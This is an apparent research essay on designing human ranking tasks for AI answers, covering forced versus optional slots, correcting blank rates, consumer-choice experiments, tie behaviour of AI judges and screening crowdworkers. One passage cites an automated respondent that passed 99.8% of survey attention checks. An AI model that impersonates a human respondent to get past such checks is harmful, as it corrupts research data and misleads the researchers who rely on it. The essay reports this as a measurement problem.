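*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about rating tasks. It starts from the observation that a person may find more than one rating reasonable. For example, someone who must answer yes or no to "Is this comment toxic?" may think the answer depends on what "toxic" means. Guerdan and colleagues call all the ratings a person finds reasonable a response set. For this question, the possible response sets are only yes, only no, and both.

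They prove that forced choices identify how common each response set is if and only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it has exactly one option for every possible response set. The yes-or-no task is not fully specified because it has two options for three sets. It would be if it had a third option, "Maybe", and an instruction to choose it whenever both other answers are reasonable.

The proof uses a table with a row for each option and a column for each response set. Each entry is the chance that a person with that response set picks that option. If people who find both answers reasonable choose at random, the table looks like this:

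| | Only yes is reasonable | Only no is reasonable | Both are reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third column is the average of the first two, so replacing two people who find both answers reasonable with one firm yes and one firm no leaves the expected votes unchanged. A 50–50 vote could come from a population split evenly between firm yes and firm no, from one in which everybody finds both answers reasonable, or from any mixture of the two. Even if the researchers knew every number in the table, they couldn't tell which.

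The same thing happens in any task where a response set contains two or more options, because that set's column is a mixture of the columns for the single options. When every response set has its own option, each column has a single 1, in a row where no other column has one, so the response sets can be read directly from the votes.

The result holds even under favourable conditions. Guerdan and colleagues assume for the theorem that raters make no mistakes, and that people with the same response set are equally likely to pick each option. (They also ran experiments on how forced choices affect the selection of AI judges.)

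The theorem concerns tasks with a fixed list of rating options, such as yes and no or win, tie and lose. Applying it to rankings is a close analogy, because a ranking form can also have too few possible responses to distinguish raters' opinions. Five answers have 120 possible forced rankings. If an opinion consists of an order and an acceptability threshold, which can fall in any of six positions from above the first answer to below the last, there are 720 possible opinions, six for each forced ranking.

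A full ranking with a movable line has 720 possible outcomes, one for each of these opinions. Five optional slots have 326, enough to record the acceptable answers in order but not the order of the rest. One required slot and two optional ones have 85.

Raters need clear instructions as well as enough outcomes. "Maybe" solves the problem in the toxicity task only because the instructions specify when to use it. Koo and colleagues' movable bar had enough positions, but its instructions were ambiguous.

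### Estimating relevance from blanks

Even with clear instructions, raters will sometimes leave out a relevant answer or rank an irrelevant one. Three numbers describe how this affects the data for a given answer:

- **i** is the share of raters who find the answer irrelevant.
- **s** is the chance that a rater who finds it relevant skips it anyway.
- **f** is the chance that a rater who finds it irrelevant ranks it anyway.

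The blank rate, b, is the share of raters who leave the answer unranked while they still have an empty slot. It combines two groups, the raters who find the answer irrelevant and leave it out, and those who find it relevant but skip it:

b = i(1 − f) + (1 − i)s

Suppose 40% of raters find the bleach answer irrelevant because it addresses a question about cotton. A quarter of the others skip it because the advice is bad, and a tenth of those who find it irrelevant rank it regardless. Then b = 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.51. For 100 raters, the figures are:

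| | Unranked | Ranked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find it irrelevant | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Find it relevant | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

A form with optional slots records only the bottom row. An analyst who treats all 51 omissions as judgments of irrelevance will overstate by 11 percentage points the share of raters who find the answer irrelevant. Without knowing s and f, the analyst cannot rule out any value of i. For example, a blank rate of 0.51 could come from raters who all find the answer relevant and skip it 51% of the time, or from raters who all find it irrelevant and rank it 49% of the time.

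If s and f are known, rearranging the formula recovers i:

i = (b − s) ÷ (1 − f − s)

In the example, i = (0.51 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.10 − 0.25) = 0.26 ÷ 0.65 = 0.40. Researchers can estimate s and f with control items, whose correct treatment they already know.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 under the name of the Rogan-Gladen estimator. They use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, write it in terms of sensitivity, the chance that the test detects a real case, and specificity, the chance that it correctly clears someone without the disease:

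True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If we treat irrelevance as the disease and an unranked answer as a positive test, sensitivity is 1 − f and specificity is 1 − s. Substituting these into the correction for test errors gives the formula for i. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI judges, estimating the error rates from answers that people have already labelled.

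### When the correction fails

The correction works only if every rater who left the answer unranked had a slot available for it. Raters who find the answer irrelevant must also leave it blank at a different rate, ideally a higher one, than raters who find it relevant. If s and f add up to 1, the two rates are equal, so the denominator is zero and the blank rate provides no information about relevance.

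A required first rank can raise f even when raters are careful. In a batch of three irrelevant answers, the rater has to rank at least one, so f averages at least 1/3. An estimate of f from batches that contain a relevant answer would be too low for a batch with none.

The estimates of s and f must also hold for the answers that researchers want to study, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Plackett-Luce implies that s depends on quality. If every slot is optional and there are enough slots for all the answers, the model gives a rater a 1/(1 + w) chance of leaving out an answer of worth w, which is 20% for the good answer and 50% for the bleach answer.

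Suppose f is 0.10 and researchers estimate s at 0.20 from control items that are as good as the good answer. If all raters find the bleach answer relevant but half skip it, the correction gives (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ 0.70, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that 43% of raters find the answer irrelevant.

The risk is greater when comparing two AI systems. Suppose 20% of judgments find system A's answers irrelevant, against 30% for system B. But A's relevant answers are poor, and raters skip 40% of them, compared with 10% of B's. With f at 0.10 for both, the blank rates are 0.50 for A and 0.34 for B. A researcher who corrects both with an average s of 0.25 estimates irrelevance at 38% for A and 14% for B. The raw blank rates wrongly make A look less relevant than B by 16 points, and the correction widens that gap to about 25.

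Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro exam set. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring error rates separately for each model before deciding whether the two models can share a correction.

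Dividing by a number below 1 also magnifies random error. If 200 raters see the bleach answer, the standard error of the blank rate is 3.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.65 raises it to 5.4 points, even if s and f are exactly right. If researchers estimate s and f from 50 control judgments each, the standard error rises to 8.3 points, and the 95% interval for i runs from about 24% to 56%.

Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which the uncertainty exceeds the estimate. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive for HIV. The correction reduced this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

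With even fewer labels, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to an AI judge that checked whether recommended items were in a catalogue. For one catalogue of films, the estimate of specificity came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. Researchers can tell from a negative rate that something is wrong, but a wrong estimate can also produce a plausible rate. In the bleach example, an estimate of 0.55 for s would give −11%, while a wrong estimate of 0.35 would give 29%.

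### One line cannot mark two boundaries

The correction estimates how many raters find an answer irrelevant, but it cannot recover what a particular rater thought. A better-placed threshold would not always help. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) defines a voter's opinion as a ranking and an acceptability threshold, with the acceptable options always at the top of the ranking. The definition also requires at least one acceptable option, so it could not describe a batch in which every answer is irrelevant.

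The line has only six possible positions in a ranking of five answers, even if it can go above first place. Each answer can be relevant or irrelevant, which makes 32 possible combinations. For any given order, the line can represent six of them. In the other 26, an irrelevant answer ranks above a relevant one, as it does for the rater who ranks the harmless lamb answer above the harmful bleach answer.

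Brams and Sanver (2009), in *Voting Systems that Combine Approval and Preference*, call rankings and approval "fundamentally different kinds of information" and note that neither necessarily follows from the other. The same is true of relevance and quality. If a rater orders the answers as good, adequate, bleach, lamb and nonsense, useful advice ends after the adequate answer and relevance ends after the bleach answer. A single line could mark either boundary, and a second would let this rater mark both. But if another rater puts the lamb answer above the bleach answer, no line can separate the relevant answers from the irrelevant ones.

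A separate relevance question can record all 32 combinations, whatever the order. If raters also rank the answers with optional slots, the question fills in the middle of the table for the bleach answer: of the 51 raters who left it out, 36 found it irrelevant and 15 found it relevant but not worth ranking. Researchers can then measure s and f on the answers they are studying instead of taking them from control items. Raters can still answer the relevance question wrongly, but a mistaken "yes" is easier to interpret than a blank with two possible meanings.

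Researchers who cannot afford to ask the question every time can ask it on a random sample of forms. Fiedler describes a method called PPI++ that suits this design. It starts from the trusted labels in the sample and adjusts them using the cheaper data from everyone:

Estimated i = share irrelevant in the sample + λ × (blank rate on the other forms − blank rate in the sample)

λ sets how much weight the blanks get, and researchers choose the value that makes the estimate most precise. If 38% of the sample find the answer irrelevant, and the blank rate is 48% in the sample and 51% elsewhere, a λ of 0.6 gives an estimate of 39.8%. The method needs a separate sample for each AI system. In Fiedler's simulations, it stayed reliable when error rates differed between models, while the shared Rogan-Gladen correction became less accurate than no correction.

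## Experiments on forcing a choice or allowing none

The Plackett-Luce model treats the option to stop as another item to rank. If the good wine-stain answer has a worth of 4 and the adequate answer a worth of 2, raters forced to choose between them pick the good answer twice as often. Adding a "neither" option with a worth of 1 changes the chances to 4/7 and 2/7, which is still two to one. Experiments on consumer choice suggest that people don't behave this way. An option to decline draws proportionally more people away from some options than from others, and people decline for several reasons besides disliking what is on offer.

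### Which options lose support

Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson's 2003 paper *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* argued that middle options lose support when people can decline to choose. Unsure buyers who have to pick a camera, for example, tend to pick a mid-priced one because it seems safest, which marketing researchers call the compromise effect. If they can leave the shop without a camera, they have another safe choice.

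In a later experiment, 400 students imagined buying household appliances, including a vacuum cleaner. Some saw two models, and others also saw a third that made one of the original two the middle option. Adding the third model raised the middle one's share by 16 percentage points among students who had to choose, but the middle one's share fell by 27 points among students who could choose none. When the descriptions left out some details, the rise was 39 points and the fall was 21. The purchases were imaginary, so declining to buy had no real consequences for the students.

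An AI answer that is moderately detailed and moderately clear may benefit from forced choices in the same way. If so, it will rank first more often when the form requires a first choice than when it has a "none of these" button, and the difference will not be spread evenly across the other answers.

The option to decline can change people's choices even when they don't use it. *Rejectable Choice Sets* (Parker and Schrift, 2011) found that it makes people consider which options are acceptable as well as which is best. They look more at each option as a whole and less at one feature across all the options, and they give more weight to features that are close to their minimum needs. A rater who must rank the wine-stain answers might put the bleach answer above the adequate one because the bleach answer is more detailed. The same rater might reverse the order if given a button to reject both,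 because they might then ask whether each answer would save the jumper. Researchers therefore can't safely combine a forced ranking from one group of raters with an acceptability threshold from another, since the two groups may have judged the answers differently.

A neutral option, which lets people avoid taking a side, has different effects. In six studies, Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar (2002) found that removing it changed judgments of options with strong good and bad features more than judgments of options that were average on everything. Without it, people also favoured the option that was better on the more important feature and were more averse to risk. The bleach answer has strong good and bad features, since its instructions are clear but would ruin the jumper. Removing a tie button could therefore affect its position more than that of the adequate answer, which only lacks detail.

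Market researchers sometimes ask for the two judgments one after the other. In a dual-response design, people pick the best option and then say whether they would buy it. In anchored best-worst scaling, people pick the best and worst items in each set and answer a further question that establishes which items meet some minimum standard. With either method, a rater who sees a batch with nothing relevant still has to pick the best of the three answers, but can pick the lamb answer and then reject it. The analyst then doesn't have to count that pick as a win. Raters may learn to expect the second question, which could change how they answer the first if Parker and Schrift are right.

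### Declining because of indecision

A rater may leave a slot blank to reject the remaining answers, to avoid deciding between them, or to finish sooner. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that help isolate indecision, because participants could postpone a choice but not avoid it.

Participants at the University of St Andrews saw all 26 possible sets of two or more headsets from a range of five. One group had to pick a headset from every set. The other group could respond "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one set at random for each participant, who then had to choose from it. One in four participants won the headset they chose.

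If the draw landed on a set where a winner had postponed, the winner paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 in the first experiment and £6 in the second. In the second experiment, anyone who saw more than a 1-in-12 chance of paying to change their mind would therefore save money on average by postponing. About a third of the participants who could postpone did so at least once, and those people postponed in nearly half of the sets.

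Participants who could postpone were also more consistent. Of these, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. An example of a contradiction is choosing headset A when B was available and later choosing B when A was available. Part of the gap exists because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the same test. The figures became 61% and 57%, which reduced the gap from 14 points to about 4.

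A personality questionnaire provides better evidence of indecision. The table shows the share of participants who never contradicted themselves, among the third who scored as most indecisive and the third who scored as least indecisive.

| | Could postpone | Had to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Most indecisive third | 78% | 47% |
| Most decisive third | 72% | 70% |

Forcing a choice made little difference to decisive people but a large difference to indecisive ones. These figures do not include the correction for fewer choices, which would probably narrow the gap for indecisive people. In a third experiment, with pairs of money lotteries, the two groups did not differ significantly in overall consistency. Even so, the headset results suggest that some of the order in a forced ranking comes from people who haven't made up their minds. Optional slots may give a cleaner order, but indecision will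 then cause some of the blanks.

Other blanks may have no sensible explanation. The first headset experiment also included sets with only one headset. Postponing the choice in these sets could only cost participants money, because they would get the same headset anyway. Yet 58 participants, about 40% of those who could postpone and had passed the other checks, did so at least once. Some may have wanted to try the headset on first, which the experiment allowed, although this could not change what they would get.

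Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these 58 people from the main analysis because their other postponements were hard to interpret, but report that the main results held when they were included. Researchers who use optional slots could add a similar check by including a batch in which every answer is plainly relevant and has a slot. A worker who leaves slots blank in that batch is probably not using blanks to reject irrelevant answers.

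### Whether difficult choices cause it

Some people seem to be more indecisive than others, but it is less clear that difficult choices make people decline to choose. Costa-Gomes and colleagues repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there. Tversky and Shafir's *Choice under Conflict* (1992) reported several studies in which people became more likely to postpone a decision when researchers added options or improved them. Dhar (1997) argued that people decline more often when the options are similarly attractive.

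If this applied to AI answers, a batch with two excellent answers could produce more blanks than a batch with one. But 40 later replications of this line of work, with 26,703 participants in total, cast doubt on it. We shouldn't assume that answers close in quality produce extra blanks, but we shouldn't rule it out for rankings either, because none of these studies tested them.

Whether people postpone a decision may depend more on its importance than on how difficult the options are. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven experiments in which people postponed important decisions more than unimportant ones, whatever the options, unless one was clearly better than the rest. This happened even when postponing cost money and brought no material benefit.

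This could affect how researchers introduce a ranking task. Suppose researchers tell one group of workers that their rankings will train a medical chatbot, and tell another group that theirs will train a film trivia chatbot. The first group might leave more slots blank for the same answers. An analyst comparing the groups' blanks would mistake the effect of the introduction for a difference in relevance.

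### Declining to save effort

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), participants took longer when they selected more options. They chose from sets of gift cards and could pick more than one. With four cards on screen, they took about 8 seconds on average when they picked one and 13 seconds when they picked all four. Gerasimou notes that single picks may have been faster because the decisions were easier or because they needed fewer clicks.

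Leaving a rank blank probably saves a crowdworker a few seconds, but not reading the answers saves much more. A worker in a hurry may therefore skim every answer, which would make the ranks they fill in as unreliable as the ones they leave blank.

In five studies reported in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found that time pressure made people less likely to postpone difficult choices but had no such effect on easy ones. Their distinction between difficult and easy choices comes from the same line of work that later replications called into question. Also, leaving a blank is the quickest way to respond to a ranking form, which isn't true of a shopping decision, so time pressure may lead crowdworkers to leave more blanks even if it leads shoppers to buy more.

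Crowdworkers who must rank every AI answer can still save effort by ranking the answers in the order they appear. Some voters do the same in elections for Australia's House of Representatives, where they must number every candidate, and Australians call this a donkey vote. If researchers shuffle the answers for each worker, these careless rankings will not favour any one system, but they will still make the systems look more alike than they are. The analyst also can't tell which ranks the worker meant. An optional slot lets the worker leave a rank blank instead, though the analyst must still work out why.

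A list with the instruction "tick every answer that addresses the question" has a similar weakness. The worker may have judged an unticked answer irrelevant or never considered it. A yes-or-no question for each answer requires an explicit "no". Careless workers can still click "no" five times, but that takes as many clicks as five honest judgments, so they have less reason to do it.

### Ties that a single choice hides

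A rater who can't choose between two answers may think they are equally good. Gerasimou tried to detect such ties in a gift-card experiment. There were six items, each a pair of gift cards worth £20, and the 138 participants saw 50 sets of two, three or four of them. At the end of the session, the computer selected one set to count. A participant who had picked every item in that set received one at random. A participant who had picked only some could choose freely among those, but choosing anything else reduced their cash payment.

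| Items in the set | Picked one | Picked two | Picked three | Picked four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 84% | 16% | | |
| Three | 46% | 47% | 7% | |
| Four | 29% | 41% | 27% | 3% |

Gerasimou then looked for the preferences that best explained each person's choices. For 100 of the 138 participants, consistent preferences explained at least 35 of the 50 choices. Of those 100, 83% had at least one tie between different items, and the average was more than three ties. Allowing only one pick would have hidden these ties, and forcing a ranking would have made each one look like a preference.

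However, some of the multiple picks were probably not ties. Participants lost nothing by picking two of three items, even if they preferred one, because they could still take their favourite at the end. Picking two also protected them from a penalty if they changed their mind between the two. Picking both items in a set of two was riskier, because the participant would receive one at random.

The table supports this reading. If people pick both items in 16.2% of pairs because those pairs are tied, then a set of three items, which contains three pairs, should have 3 × 0.162 = 0.49 tied pairs on average. Participants picked all three items in 6.6% of these sets, and each of those sets has three tied pairs, which accounts for 0.20 tied pairs per set. The remaining 0.29 means that, if people never made mistakes, at most 29% of the sets could have exactly two items tied for first. Participants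 picked exactly two items in 47% of the sets.

Many participants may therefore have picked every item they would be happy to receive, which is closer to applying an acceptability threshold than to reporting a tie. Raters asked to tick "the best answers" could also differ in how they interpret the task, unless the instructions specify whether an answer must be tied for first place or just good enough.

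### Forced ratings and the choice of an AI judge

Forced choices can also mislead researchers about which AI model to use as a judge. Guerdan and colleagues proved a theorem about what forced ratings can identify in principle, and ran experiments to estimate how much it matters in practice. They tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. In one format, the models had to choose a single rating for each item, and in the other they chose every rating that could reasonably apply.

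The existing datasets contained only people's forced ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated which other ratings those people would have found reasonable. The simulation used a number called β, the chance that a person who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They repeated the analysis over a range of β values.

Suppose 40 out of 100 people call a comment toxic and 60 call it not toxic. If β is 0.3, then 18 of the 60 would also have accepted "toxic", so 58 people find that rating reasonable. A moderator might want to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. Under that rule, the moderator would leave the comment up based on the forced ratings but remove it based on the simulated ratings.

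On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight judges and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers used forced ratings. Judged against the simulated ratings, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's, the largest loss in the study. On another task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the judge with the highest score on a standard agreement measure based on forced ratings was also the best at estimating how often the property occurs.

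Guerdan and colleagues took the range for β from the AI judges, whose answers in both formats they could compare. These values varied widely, for example from 0.1 to 0.53 across models for the fluency of summaries. People's values could lie outside the range. The simulation also used one value of β for each task, though β probably varies between clear and ambiguous comments. The 30% figure is therefore less certain than the general finding that forced ratings can lead to choosing the wrong judge.

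Among the agreement scores that use only forced ratings, the best one compared the full distribution of people's votes with the model's. It performed almost as well as scores based on the simulated ratings until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Scores that reduced people's votes to a single correct rating did worse, even when β was small.

In the simulations, having both kinds of rating for just 100 items removed most of the problem. Researchers could use those items to estimate how people turn several reasonable ratings into one forced choice, and the judges they then selected were almost as good as those selected with both kinds of rating for every item. Researchers collecting rankings of AI answers could similarly ask a sample of raters to mark every rank that each answer could reasonably have. This would show which parts of the order raters care about, but researchers would still need a separate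 question to learn whether any answer was relevant.

The judges in these experiments, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Newer judges may handle ambiguous items differently, but they can't recover information that people left out of the forced ratings.

### Ties from AI judges

Koo and colleagues tried a tie option with AI judges in 2023, and more recent work shows that its use depends strongly on the instructions. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash on pairs of answers in which one displayed citations or source labels. When two answers to general-knowledge questions had the same content, GPT-5.5 preferred the one with citations 86% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude and 47% for DeepSeek.

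A common remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations and formatting. Zhao and colleagues wrote five versions of the instructions, from a plain request for a preference to a strict rule that required a tie when both answers had the same substance. The stricter instructions stopped judges from choosing a worse answer because of its citations, which had happened in up to half of cases. But they also made judges declare ties between answers that differed in quality, and some judges started doing this before the strictest version.

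To tell good ties from bad ones, the researchers had two people check the pairs.

| Pairs | What the two people decided | What a tie from the judge means |
|---|---|---|
| 200 pairs with similar content | Both called 183 pairs equivalent | The judge is correct |
| 100 pairs with a slight difference in detail | Both preferred the more specific answer in only 1 pair | The judge is reasonably unsure |
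| 100 pairs in which one answer left out a necessary step | Both preferred the fuller answer in 91 pairs | The judge has missed a real difference |

When one answer was correct and the other was wrong, the judges still chose the correct one at least 93% of the time. An accuracy test on such pairs would therefore not have shown that the instructions made the judges worse at recognising smaller differences.

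Zhao and colleagues also split the job into two steps. The judge first rewrote both answers without their citations, keeping the reasoning and noting any missing support, and then compared the rewritten versions. This way, judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the pairs with a missing step. Asking people about relevance and quality separately has a similar benefit, but here the first step removes a distraction instead of collecting a judgment.

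Both answers reached the correct conclusion in the pairs with a missing step, so the experiment did not test whether a judge can distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. Testing that would require a "both bad" option and pairs of answers that people had already agreed to reject.

### The missing comparison

Unlike shoppers, crowdworkers judge on someone else's behalf and usually get paid whether or not they find anything acceptable, so the share of people who decline to buy a vacuum cleaner gives little idea of how many slots crowdworkers will leave blank. The effect of a reject button on the order of the answers is more likely to apply to crowdworkers, because raters who can reject an answer also have to consider whether it is acceptable. The finding that forced choices hide ties and indecision is also more likely to apply, since a ranking form without ties gives raters no way to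 record either.

None of these experiments randomly assigned crowdworkers to rank the same AI answers with either forced or optional slots. Such an experiment could also test why workers leave slots blank, if the researchers controlled which answers appeared together. For example, the three explanations for blanks predict different results if workers must fill the first rank, may fill two more, and are told to rank every answer that addresses the question.

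| Batch | If workers are rejecting irrelevant answers | If they are undecided | If they are saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The good answer, the adequate answer and one that says only "Wash it" | Few blanks | Few blanks | Some blanks |
| Three equally good answers | Few blanks | Many blanks | Some blanks |
| The good answer, the lamb answer and the nonsense answer | Many blanks | Few blanks | Some blanks |

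To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in blanks from 20% to 30%, researchers would need only about 290 judgments of each kind of batch, or more if each worker judged several. They could also give some workers a form that required them to fill every slot and others a separate relevance question. If workers ranked the bleach answer above the adequate one on the forced form but below it on the others, the option to reject an answer would have changed their preferences as well as revealing their thresholds for accepting one.

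## Experiments on screening crowdworkers

A blank is evidence about an answer only if the worker read the answer, so researchers screen workers by their record on the platform, a badge, a test or their behaviour in a trial. Most of these filters were developed before workers could hand a task to a chatbot, and much of the evidence for them comes from Mechanical Turk, which has since closed.

### Approval rates and task counts

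An approval rate, the share of a worker's past work that clients accepted, is a weak guide to quality because clients rarely reject anything. Mechanical Turk automatically approved work if the client did nothing for 30 days, according to its closure notice (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026). Even researchers who find bad work may not reject it. For *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) recruited 200 workers with approval rates of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks each. Sixty-two of them failed a simple attention check, but the researchers did not reject their work, so the workers' approval rates stayed high.

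A minimum task count makes the approval rate less sensitive to a single rejection. One rejection leaves a worker with a rate of 90% after ten tasks but 99.9% after a thousand. The minimum also selects for experienced workers, though the 62 workers who failed had plenty of experience.

Workers with similar approval rates may be much more likely to use AI on one platform than on another. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a five-minute survey to about 50 workers on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all with approval rates above 98%. They flagged 8% of the Prolific workers and 84% of the Mechanical Turk workers, who either admitted using AI or copied and pasted in ways that suggested it.

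Approval rates also don't show which workers use AI. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to their submission records in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). Clients approved 99.6% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT and 99.7% of the rest. The instructions had explicitly banned AI for 60 of the assisted submissions, and clients paid for all 60.

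### Badges and qualification tests

Mechanical Turk also gave some workers a Masters badge, without clear criteria. *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) compared this badge with short qualification tests, using photographs of cattle. In the easy task, workers said whether a balloon-like membrane was visible behind a cow, a sign that it was calving. In the hard task, they said whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose one of four descriptions of the scene. Each task had its own qualification test, and the researchers tried using each test to screen workers for both tasks.

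| Filter | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 64.5% |
| Masters badge | 94.4% | 52.8% |
| Passed the easy test | 93.2% | 71.7% |
| Passed the hard test | 96.4% | 76.1% |

The hard test selected the most accurate workers for both tasks. The badge helped on the easy task, but on the hard task, workers with the badge did worse than workers selected without a filter.

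One reason may be that the hard test let through fewer lucky guessers. The easy test required 8 correct answers out of 10 with two options each, so someone guessing at random would pass about once in 18 attempts. The hard test required 5 out of 7 with five options each, so a guesser would pass about once in 200. Morinaga and colleagues suggest that the tests also measured general diligence, because each test improved accuracy on the other task too.

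The differences between filters may be less certain than they look because, although the researchers had thousands of labels, each filtered group had only 16 to 26 workers. Another group of two dozen badge-holders might have done better on the hard task.

A qualification test can also closely resemble the main task. For *RANKGEN*, a system that picks the best continuation of a passage, Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) screened raters with 20 pairs and a pass mark of 80%. A test of this length keeps out guessers much better than mediocre raters. Someone guessing would have a 0.6% chance of passing, while a rater who is right 70% of the time would have a 24% chance and one who is right 90% of the time would have a 96% chance.

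### A long screening process

Zhang, Mille and colleagues wanted workers who could judge machine-written summaries of articles. Their qualification test began with training on six criteria, such as whether a summary was faithful to the article and captured its main points. Workers explained the instructions in their own words, then judged three summaries. The researchers compared the workers' answers with their own ratings and allowed one mistake.

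| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Met the approval and experience requirements and took the test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake | 26 |
| Finished a ten-part endurance task | 12 |
| Finished the 30-part final task | 8 |

The endurance task took about an hour, and workers passed by finishing it, so it measured persistence more than care. One of the 12 who passed had usually submitted scores in less time than it takes to read the article. A trial round needs its own standard for good work, as in Koo and colleagues' hand-checked trial, or it will select people who are merely willing to continue.

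In the final task, workers scored how much information two summaries shared. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.53 for the eight workers and 0.08 for another 276 who had not gone through the screening.

The eight workers agreed with each other about as well as the experts did among themselves (0.52), but they did not clearly agree with the experts. On a sample of 50 questions, the correlation between the workers' scores and the experts' was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the two groups agreed. GPT-4's scores on the same questions had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts', so the researchers would probably have noticed if the workers had matched the experts as closely.

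The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who passed the endurance task. The qualification test paid $1, or $2 an hour by the researchers' estimate, and 174 of the 200 people who took it earned nothing further.

### Attention checks and repeated items

An attention check tests whether a worker reads the instructions. In the summary study, the check was a highlighted note with instructions to ignore the question and select particular answers. Removing everyone who failed raised average agreement on the qualification test from 0.25 to 0.41, which is good evidence that the check caught careless workers.

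AI systems easily pass attention checks. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials. But a person who uses AI for only part of a survey may still fail. Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question about a paragraph. All the chatbots they tried answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of other respondents. Perhaps the suspected AI users pasted in AI text for the written answers and clicked carelessly elsewhere. Attention checks are therefore still worth including in a ranking task, where workers mostly click.

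Researchers can measure a worker's consistency by showing them the same batch twice, some time apart, and comparing the responses. A consistent worker can still be inaccurate. If a worker judges relevance wrongly 10% of the time, at random, the two verdicts on an answer will match when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of a match is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The chance is the same for a worker who is wrong 90% of the time. A worker who always ranks the longest answer first will be perfectly consistent in their first choice. Researchers should also shuffle the answers before repeating a batch, because otherwise a worker who ranks them in the order shown will look reliable.

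### How often workers use AI

The best recent evidence suggests that AI help is rare on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues examined 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026 and found that workers had used ChatGPT on 1% of them, with no detectable rise over time. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it on a study at least once. The top 5% of users, 21 people, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, but the published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT on only about 5 or 6% of their own submissions.

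The true figure could be higher, since the researchers could not see workers' use of other chatbots, which most of these workers also used. It could also be higher for rankings of AI answers, because AI help was more common in longer tasks and a worker can easily paste a question and five answers into a chatbot and ask it to rank them. More than half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's detector for AI-assisted responses covers only open-ended responses.

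Much higher figures often measure something else. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowdworkers had noticed AI-written ones. That share could be large even if few responses were AI-written. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (June 2026), 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, but people also do that for reasons other than using AI. An older estimate that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI came from a summarising task, which chatbots do well.

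Asking workers not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin flagged four of the 50 Prolific workers who took the ordinary survey for suspected AI use, and none of the 50 they asked to avoid AI, though a difference of four people could be due to chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful. Suspected AI use fell but stayed above 27%, and 29% of responses were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

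### Automated respondents and the platforms' defences

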